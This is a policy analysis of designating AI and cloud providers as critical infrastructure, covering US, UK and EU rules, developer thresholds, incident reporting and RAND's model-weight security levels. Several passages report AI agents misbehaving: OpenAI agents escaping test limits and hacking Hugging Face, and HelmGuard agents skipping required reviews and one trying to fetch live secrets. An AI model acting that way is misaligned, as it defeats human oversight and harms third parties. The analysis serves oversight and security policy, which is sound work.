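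In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and Amazon distributed the compromised version through a widely used marketplace. According to ARI, the code failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker altered the software around the model, not the model itself, but the incident shows how quickly one compromised AI product could reach many users.

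Supporters can point to gaps in existing rules. Federal security requirements for cloud services protect the government's own data, and the American Security Project notes that they don't extend to the private companies that run most critical infrastructure. However, information technology is already a critical infrastructure sector, which CISA leads and which includes cloud computing. ARI responds that AI faces threats not found elsewhere, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights, and distillation, in which a rival queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers.

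AI companies would probably benefit somewhat from coordination, because a company that detects a distillation campaign can warn others about the accounts involved. But the government can organise much of this coordination without a new sector. CDO Magazine describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that brings together AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies to find and fix software flaws. It was created under the June 2026 executive order on AI.

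The strongest objection to designating AI a critical infrastructure sector is that designation would mainly improve coordination. If the main problem is that nobody can compel a provider to fix its security, more coordination will not solve it. If the main problem is poor coordination, officials could start by improving coordination in the existing information technology sector. ARI asks for both a designation and new powers from Congress, and the new powers matter more for audits.

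### Space and the bioeconomy

CISA suggested using its framework to evaluate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries built on biology, such as engineering microbes to make drugs). In 2023 a successor to the Solarium Commission recommended designating space systems, arguing that adversaries had already attacked them and that other sectors depended on them.

NSM-22 did not make space or the bioeconomy a critical infrastructure sector. Officials said space was already so much a part of many other sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

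ARI replies that space already had regulators, including the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission, whereas no such authority covers AI. This doesn't quite address the officials' explanation that space runs through every other sector. ARI makes the same point about AI, but as a reason to designate it. ARI also says, fairly persuasively, that AI's risks are more distinctive than those of the bioeconomy.

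### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that AI doesn't need its own sector. Matt Hayden, a former DHS assistant secretary, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover frontier models one day, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. As a middle course, AI could become a subsector, with CISA remaining in the lead. This could work as it did for election systems, which DHS made a subsector of government facilities in January 2017. State officials got free help and a forum, and the federal government did not gain control of elections.

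Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over the lead role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken a larger part in AI policy under President Trump. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the ARI paper, replied that CISA already works across departments and has a legal mission suited to the job. Her argument is sensible in principle, but CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and still had only an acting director in late 2026. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the new group, and that experts thought its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

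CISA had claimed a role for itself a week before that article appeared. Its October strategy includes leading national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies such as superintelligence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that the acting director, Nick Andersen, had earlier said CISA would be active in securing AI models, using AI for defence, and helping organisations govern their use of AI.

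A more political objection is that the designation could expand surveillance. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in The American Prospect, reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for a designation that would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share information about American citizens. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the designation's main effect would be more monitoring of people who criticise AI.

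Those sources are hard to check, and the laws on sharing cyber threat data don't support the strongest version of the claim. The 2015 law covered technical signs of an attack, applied to companies in any industry and required them to remove personal details they knew to be irrelevant. Physical security gives more reason for concern. Activists have attacked data-centre equipment with homemade explosives, according to the American Security Project, and officials trying to prevent more attacks may also monitor lawful protesters. More than a dozen states have also raised penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure since 2017, mostly in response to pipeline protests. Those states write their own definitions of critical infrastructure, but a federal designation would give legislators an easy reason to add data centres.

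Supporters can reply that neither group's proposal includes a power to monitor critics. ARI wants intelligence agencies to assess the risks to the AI sector and share their findings with companies as far as the law allows. A presidential memorandum could also limit the sharing of information about individuals to specific threats of violence or sabotage, though neither group proposes this.

Designating AI a critical infrastructure sector could also increase secrecy. Under a 2002 law, security information that companies voluntarily give DHS about critical infrastructure is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and litigants generally can't use it in civil suits. AI companies can probably claim this protection already, because the law uses the general definition of critical infrastructure. A designation would put their claim on firmer legal ground, which might lead them to use the protection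 more. Officials could then get better information while the public gets less.

Some supporters worry instead about too much regulation. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* calls for designation now but says it shouldn't become a "regulatory hammer". It favors shared expectations about recovering quickly from attacks over fixed checklists, which go out of date. An opponent of compulsory checks and a group that wants enforceable standards can both support designation because the term commits them to so little.

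### Lists that name individual firms

The United States also has lists that name individual organisations, which are closer to European-style designation. Section 9 of a 2013 executive order by President Obama required DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could cause catastrophic damage to a region or the whole country. DHS notifies the owners confidentially, and they get priority for federal help. The order barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products, which has long been an obstacle to naming cloud providers.

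The Solarium Commission wanted Congress to create a legal category of "systemically important critical infrastructure", whose operators would receive special help and liability protection but have to meet security requirements. PubKGroup notes that the discussion extended to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because so many other services rely on their clouds. The House passed a version of the proposal in 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law after industry groups objected.

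NSM-22 then required CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. Much like the British test, this one is based on consequences, and a large cloud provider would seem to meet it easily. But officials use the list to decide whom to help first, and being listed does not require an organisation to undergo an audit. ARI wants the government to identify such entities within AI.

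Neither list is public, so outsiders can't easily tell who is on it or how actively officials maintain it. The future of the newer list is uncertain because President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22, in March 2025, but the American Security Project still treated the memorandum as the governing framework in June 2026.

The administration is also building a National Risk Register with CISA's help. The register will identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. Such a register could include the loss of a major cloud region without naming the company that runs it.

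### Where Washington stands in December 2026

AI was still not a critical infrastructure sector when Boguslaw wrote on 20 November. The administration's published policy makes a new sector look unlikely, though the president could create one with a signature. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), issued in June, calls for fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles across the infrastructure sectors, whereas a new sector would normally bring new councils. The strategy also says federal investment should produce measurable results "instead of merely enforcing compliance". It mentions "setting and enforcing measurable expectations" for infrastructure, but not who would enforce them.

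CISA's October strategy commits the agency to start reviewing its services within 60 days, by about Christmas, and to produce an implementation plan by late April 2027. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. The 2021 law may also reopen the question, since it requires DHS to re-evaluate the list of sectors at least every five years, and CISA published its framework in November 2021.

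Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their committees. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the administration's March cyber strategy "impressively underachieving" (Threat Beat, *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*).

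A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write AI bills and respond when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. The most developed audit proposal in Lau and colleagues' roundup is Representative Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act, which would require audits where AI systems help build new models. The bill targets model developers, so it might not cover a cloud company that only rents out chips.

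Democrats could use their majorities to hold hearings, demand documents and ask CISA why it has no plan for AI infrastructure. Passing a law that compels audits would be much harder, because they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Any such law before 2029 would need Republican votes and probably the president's signature.

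## Whether model developers should be designated too

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals sell access to models that banks, hospitals and software companies increasingly build on. Most customers could switch models much faster than they could switch cloud providers, which weakens the case for designating developers on the same grounds as Amazon or Microsoft. But developers can also cause harm that has little to do with how many customers they have, and laws in the EU and some American states already single them out for that reason.

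### Replacing a model and replacing a cloud

A company that changes cloud providers has to move its databases, rebuild its login rules and rewrite any software that used the old provider's own services. Changing model developers is usually easier because the company's data can stay where it is. Its software sends text to a developer's API and gets text back, so an engineer can often connect it to another developer's model within a day.

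Checking the new model takes longer, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Suppose a bank uses a model to draft reports on suspicious payments, and wants staff to review 2,000 of the new model's drafts before relying on it. At five minutes a draft, that is about 167 hours, or roughly a week for four people. If the bank had paid for a version trained on its own past reports, it would have to repeat that training too, since the developer keeps the adapted model.

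The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and compute providers account for 79 percent of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of model access for 54 percent. Even if the three providers in each group had equal shares, the cloud group would contribute about 2,080 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the model group about 970. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan.

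These figures are a rough guide. A bank trying out a chatbot and a bank that screens every payment with a model each count as one relationship. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) drew responses from 196 firms, but most of its detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part.

The survey also suggests that a model outage would do limited damage today. About 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2 percent gave any agent broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. If the model stopped, staff would mostly work more slowly. But outside suppliers already provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms consider most important, compared with 39 percent of all their AI systems,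 so firms depend on suppliers more where a failure would matter most.

Customers can design their systems to make switching models easier. Firms that use advanced models for cyber defence told the FCA that most of the value comes from the harness, meaning the tools, data and controls around a model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* adds that a modular harness can make it easier to replace one model with another. A firm that buys its harness from the model's developer loses much of this flexibility.

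Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer another way to avoid depending on a developer. A customer with a copy can keep running it even if the developer goes bankrupt. But the customer still needs chips, which most would rent from a cloud company, so they would depend on a compute provider instead. American agencies may also have fewer open-weight models to choose from. According to MeriTalk, a House bill called the China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

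### When many customers switch at once

Switching is easy for one customer partly because other customers aren't switching at the same time. If four developers each handled a quarter of all requests and one failed, the other three would each need to serve a third more traffic, possibly within hours, and they may not have the chips to do it. Some developers also depend on their rivals' data centres. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, so a bank that keeps both an Anthropic model and a Google model may be less protected than it thinks.

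Governments can also remove several models at the same time. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

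Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, said such decisions revealed a threat to British public services, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Contracts with two American developers would not protect a British customer from an order covering both, but an open-weight model the customer had already downloaded would keep working.

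A model can also harm many customers at once without going offline. If a developer updates a model that hundreds of banks use for fraud screening, and the new version misses a certain kind of fraud, all of those banks will miss it while their systems appear to run normally. Regulators who look only at how quickly customers could switch would overlook this risk, because customers won't switch until someone notices the error.

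### The Treasury Committee's request

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) recommended that the UK Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence on possible designations. It added that existing rules already require financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they use, including AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

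When the Treasury designated four cloud companies in July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision and said "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider designating specific AI firms (quoted in Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5*, 2026). Her comment was milder than the January recommendation, which covered both AI and cloud providers and set a deadline. Mondaq reports that the committee wants the matter monitored closely as financial firms use more AI.

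The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the five firms that the Treasury added in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them, and no specialist model developer is on the EU list either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists and also train models, but the British designation of Google Cloud covers Google's Gemini models only if the Treasury has counted access to them among Google Cloud's material services.

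Regulators can ask AWS about Anthropic when a bank uses Anthropic's models through AWS, but not when the bank buys directly from Anthropic.

The Treasury could designate a developer without a new law if it believed that a failure could threaten the UK financial system. The survey gives it little reason to believe that yet, although the Treasury may have better evidence than what firms reported. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI. In the EU, officials told Reuters in December that AI companies would probably come under financial supervision.

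Information Matters objects to how Britain makes these decisions. The regulations designating the four cloud companies ran to two pages and had no impact assessment, and the Treasury consulted only the regulators and the companies. Designating a model developer in the same way would be a significant judgement about which foreign companies British finance can't do without.

### Laws that already single out developers

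The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) to train it.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the time needed to reach the threshold is

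10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in a month. At $2 per chip-hour, a price assumed for illustration, the computing would cost about $14 million, so companies much smaller than OpenAI could train such a model.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, capabilities, input and output types, and reach. The act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

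The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California and New York combine compute and revenue thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

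Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold and adds annual audits from 2028. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws. All three require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal mainly with certifiers and auditors, and neither would designate developers for mandatory audits. SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and would give those developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct.

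Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The draft sets the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. Each large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of model weights and decisions to use models internally. It would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit its compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

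Lau and colleagues report that the audits would happen twice a year. The draft would also block states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Civil society, AI safety and labour groups criticised that provision, which could displace the Illinois audits before they produce many results.

### Voluntary schemes and a compulsory review

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* explains that officials would test this ability with a classified benchmark and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing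 it to trusted partners.

The order says that this framework doesn't authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Developers can refuse to take part. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have applied the same standard to two companies, whereas anyone can read the EU's criteria. But a public benchmark would show attackers which capabilities the government worries about and help developers train models to score below the threshold.

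On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (NDTV Profit, September 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). No court can enforce the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest sellers of cloud services, did not sign it, so an audit regime based on it would miss much of the infrastructure that the signatories' models run on.

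Voluntary schemes can start quickly, and companies may share more with officials who can't punish them. But the schemes are weakest when a company has something to hide or a deadline to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already responded to the June order by proposing compulsory third-party testing.

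Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House on 10 November that would create a compulsory version of the review. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

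A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The bill would establish what a model can do, but not whether the developer guards the weights well or whether hospitals could cope without the model. Answering those questions would require an audit of the company and its customers. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill for the next Congress to consider it.

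### Choosing a test

Training compute is the earliest signal available. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a regulator can compare the figure with the bill for renting chips. It can also be used to designate a company that has no customers yet, which suits a law about dangerous capabilities because a thief can copy a model's weights before its release.

However, compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, and a company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, released in December 2024. By the calculation above, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold, yet V3 became one of the world's best-known models. The EU's business-user test may not help either, since people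 can download an open-weight model without registering.

A revenue threshold is easy to check against company accounts, and it exempts start-ups that can't afford a compliance department. But revenue is a weak measure of danger, and which companies the threshold covers depends on which revenue counts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, applies to companies that earn at least $500 million from AI, according to POLITICO's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). SB 53 counts a developer's total revenue. Meta's total revenue far exceeds either threshold, but most of it comes from advertising, and Meta could dispute how much of that advertising revenue comes from AI.

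Designating developers by how many organisations depend on their models comes closest to the purpose of the British and EU financial rules. It would include a developer whose model runs in most hospitals, whatever the model cost to train. But it would miss the danger shown by the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, without any customer using them. Some American proposals therefore also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary could suspend such use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

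A government could also name the companies directly. That takes little time when the leading developers are well known, and officials can consider facts that no threshold covers, such as a record of security failures. But without published criteria, a company can't tell why it was chosen or how to get off the list, and officials can use the power to reward or punish companies. Members of both parties in Congress asked about the legal basis for the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

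The four invented companies below show how much the results differ. The last column assumes that a regulator counts critical users in every sector, which neither the EU nor the UK financial regime does.

| Company | EU presumption, 10²⁵ operations | California, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Number of critical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: one model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $60 million in revenue, few customers | Selected | Lighter duties only | Not selected |
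| Medical-notes company: model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, $90 million in revenue, used by 900 hospitals | Not selected | Not selected | Selected |
| Hosting company: runs other developers' open-weight models for 400 banks, $700 million in revenue | Not selected | Not selected | Selected |
| Large developer: model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion in revenue, thousands of critical customers | Selected | All duties | Selected |

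The medical-notes company is the hardest case for the existing laws. The European Commission could designate its model despite the low compute, but 900 hospitals are far fewer than 10,000 business users. The other criteria mostly concern capability, and the model may be ordinary. The harm would come from 900 hospitals losing their notes on the same morning, or from an altered model changing the doses in those notes.

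A rule that combines tests must specify whether a company has to meet all of them or only one. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so they exclude a laboratory that meets only the compute threshold, even though its weights would be worth stealing. Requiring either one would include the laboratory, but also a supermarket chain with $500 million in revenue and a small model for forecasting sales.

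It would probably be better to base each duty on a test that fits it. Compute or measured capability could trigger duties to protect weights, and the number of critical users could trigger duties to keep the service running and warn customers before a model changes. The laboratory would then have to protect its weights but wouldn't need an outage plan for hospitals it doesn't serve. The medical-notes company would need an outage plan and enough security to prevent tampering with its model. Revenue could determine how often an auditor visits and who pays.

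## What security duties designation brings

Designation improves security only if it imposes duties on the provider. Engineers usually sort these duties by three aims. Availability means that the service keeps running, and it failed in the AWS outage of October 2025. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read data or copy models, and it failed when attackers stole officials' email from Microsoft in 2023. Integrity means that nobody alters data, software or models without permission, and it failed when someone put malicious instructions in Amazon's coding assistant.

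Preventing outages can conflict with preventing intrusions. Microsoft's engineers used to manually replace the keys that sign consumer logins, but they stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a large outage, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. The key that hackers used in 2023 was therefore seven years old. A regulator that judges a company mainly by its outages gives it a reason to make the same choice.

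### What suppliers to banks must do

Regulators oversee only the systemic services that a UK critical third party supplies to the financial sector, and not the rest of its business, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* notes. For those services, the firm must:

- map the staff, technology, sites and subcontractors on which each service depends, within a year of designation
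- set the most disruption it considers tolerable, and test each year whether it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis
- write an incident playbook and rehearse it with some of its financial customers, within a year and then every two years
- report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers as soon as practicable, with updates and a final account
- assess its own compliance after three months and then every year, and give customers a summary

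The four cloud companies designated in July 2026 had to submit interim self-assessments by mid-October and have until July 2027 to finish mapping what their services depend on. A good map of AWS in 2025 would have shown how much depended on the DynamoDB database, but only a rehearsal could have revealed how badly recovery from a failure would stall.

Most of these duties aim to keep services running, because Parliament wrote the law to protect financial stability. Designated companies must also report serious threats to the confidentiality or integrity of banks' data. But if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's model weights from a designated cloud company's machines, no bank would lose service or data. The company would therefore probably not have to report the theft to the financial regulators, even if it did more harm than a day's outage.

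The EU's DORA covers more areas on paper. The lead overseer assesses how well a critical provider protects the availability, confidentiality and integrity of data, how it guards its data centres, how it tests its systems, and how easily customers can move their data out. The act doesn't specify the standard a provider must meet. The overseer issues recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. Much of what a provider must do therefore depends on private exchanges with its overseer and on its contracts with banks.

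### Reporting within 24 and 72 hours

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill moves the emphasis from continuity to security. The existing regulations require cloud companies to limit the effect of incidents on the continuity of their services, and to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts a service. An intruder who takes control of a cloud's management system and waits causes no disruption, so the company need not report the intrusion. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), all the regulated sectors together made 13 reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The government's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year before September 2025. The gap is large, although many of those incidents probably fell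 outside the regulated sectors.

The bill would require cloud companies, data-centre operators and other regulated firms to report hidden intrusions of this kind and ransomware attacks, as well as outages. They would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. They currently have 72 hours to notify, according to Mondaq.

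The 24-hour limit would do little for customers during an outage. AWS recovered from its October 2025 outage before such a notice would have been due. The limit matters more for breaches, which can continue for weeks. After the full report, a provider would also have to identify and notify the customers who had probably been harmed. If this rule had applied to Microsoft in 2023, customers on cheaper plans could have learned of the intrusion without buying detailed logs. But the duty starts only once the provider knows of the breach, and a customer noticed the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did.

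Warnings also have to be believable. A genuine notice asking customers to change their passwords looks much like a fraudulent one. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) cites a survey for Exclaimer, an email company with a commercial interest in the subject, in which 46 percent of British adults had doubted whether a message was genuine. Providers could agree a channel for warnings with their customers in advance.

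How many incidents companies report will depend on a few words in the bill. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would change the test in the reporting clause from "capable of having" to "likely to have". Suppose an intruder has planted a way into a cloud's control system, and the company estimates a 5 percent chance that anyone will use it to cause serious damage. "Capable of having" seems to cover that case, but "likely to have" probably does not. The wider wording will produce more reports of little value, but only it reliably covers intrusions that prepare for a later attack.

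The bill was close to becoming law in December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December.

Several other laws set deadlines of their own:

| Law | Who reports | First notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill | Cloud, data-centre and IT service companies, among others | 24 hours | Full report within 72 hours |
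| UK critical third party rules | Designated suppliers | As soon as practicable | Updates and a final report |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU DORA | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 after learning of it | Update within 72 hours, then a final report |
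| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours, then a final report |

The product makers' deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026 (Mondaq, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*), more than a year before the act's main requirements. One attack on a cloud company in Europe could trigger most of these reports at once. In October the EU's member states agreed to seek a single entry point in each country for reports under several laws (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate this with the European Parliament.

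### The October amendment on AI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the British government looked again at its bill. On 12 October it said it would consider how to strengthen protection against AI risks and how to learn from near misses (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026)). A week later it tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government also promised to share information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

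Critics disagree about whether the clause is too broad or too narrow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, of the security company HelmGuard, objects in the opinion article *Cyber security* that it applies only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Under that wording, the clause would not cover a company that never supervised its agents, because the company had no control to lose.

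Both could be right, since a clause can apply to companies everywhere but only in rare circumstances. Ministers have not yet made those circumstances clear, though the regulations will settle much of this. When Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Near misses are the larger gap. HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews, and its defences stopped one that tried to fetch secrets from its live systems. Miller expects companies to report such events voluntarily, if at all. In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports state whether a new kind of machine-learning failure was involved, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). His proposal would only have added this detail to reports that companies already had to make.

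### Security in exchange for electricity

The UK is also trying to raise security standards through incentives. Its Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October 2026, gives "strategic" data centres help getting electricity if they pass five tests. They must pay a fair share of energy costs, invest in local communities, meet environmental standards, create jobs and use British suppliers, and strengthen national security.

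To meet the security test, providers need to supply secure computing for the National Health Service and other public services, share information with the government and the NCSC, and keep their cyber security above the baseline. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) points out that the covenant is policy without the force of law, and that the government has yet to define "strategic".

Data centres of all kinds account for about 73 gigawatts of requested grid connections, while Britain's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 gigawatts. A developer facing a wait into the 2030s would probably accept demanding security conditions to move up the queue. But the government's bargaining power is greatest before it grants the connection, and a site may operate for decades afterwards. Unless the conditions also appear in a contract or licence, the government would have little to withdraw if security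 later declined. Existing sites with enough power have no reason to take part.

### Protecting model weights

None of these regimes specifies how well a company must protect model weights. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the type of attacker each should probably stop. The budgets and measures below are rough illustrations from the report.

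| Level | Attacker | Resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | About $1,000 and a few days | Prompt software updates, two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | About $10,000 and several weeks | Weights kept off staff laptops, penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About $1 million and several months | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on insiders |
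| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | About $10 million, 100 people and a year | Tight limits on outgoing data, hardware that protects weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, 1,000 people and several years | Completely isolated networks, specially designed hardware |

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large and answers are small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. Suppose that 500 people are using it at once and each receives 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes a token. The answers add up to 100,000 bytes a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at that rate and a thief hides in one percent of it, copying the weights takes

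10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 10⁹ seconds,

or about 32 years. With a million simultaneous users, the cap has to be 2,000 times higher, and the same theft takes about six days. The measure therefore protects a model that only the developer's staff use much better than it protects a popular product, unless the developer also limits each group of machines separately. A thief who can compress the weights needs less time in either case.

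In September 2024, the University of Cambridge paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated that no company was meeting SL3. Some companies have improved since. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The controls were aimed mainly at attackers below the level of a determined state. This is the company's own account, and without an outside check against a common scale, nobody can rank the developers or confirm that any of them has reached SL3.

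RAND designed its security levels around the theft of model weights. Even a company that kept its weights perfectly secret could have its training data altered or lose service for a week. SL5 may make outages longer, because engineers can't repair an isolated network remotely. A duty to reach a given level would therefore need accompanying duties on availability and integrity.

### What the provider controls and what the customer controls

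Cloud contracts divide security between the two sides, an arrangement known as the shared responsibility model. The division depends on what the customer buys. This is the usual pattern, though contracts vary:

| | Customer rents machines | Provider runs the customer's model | Customer uses a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
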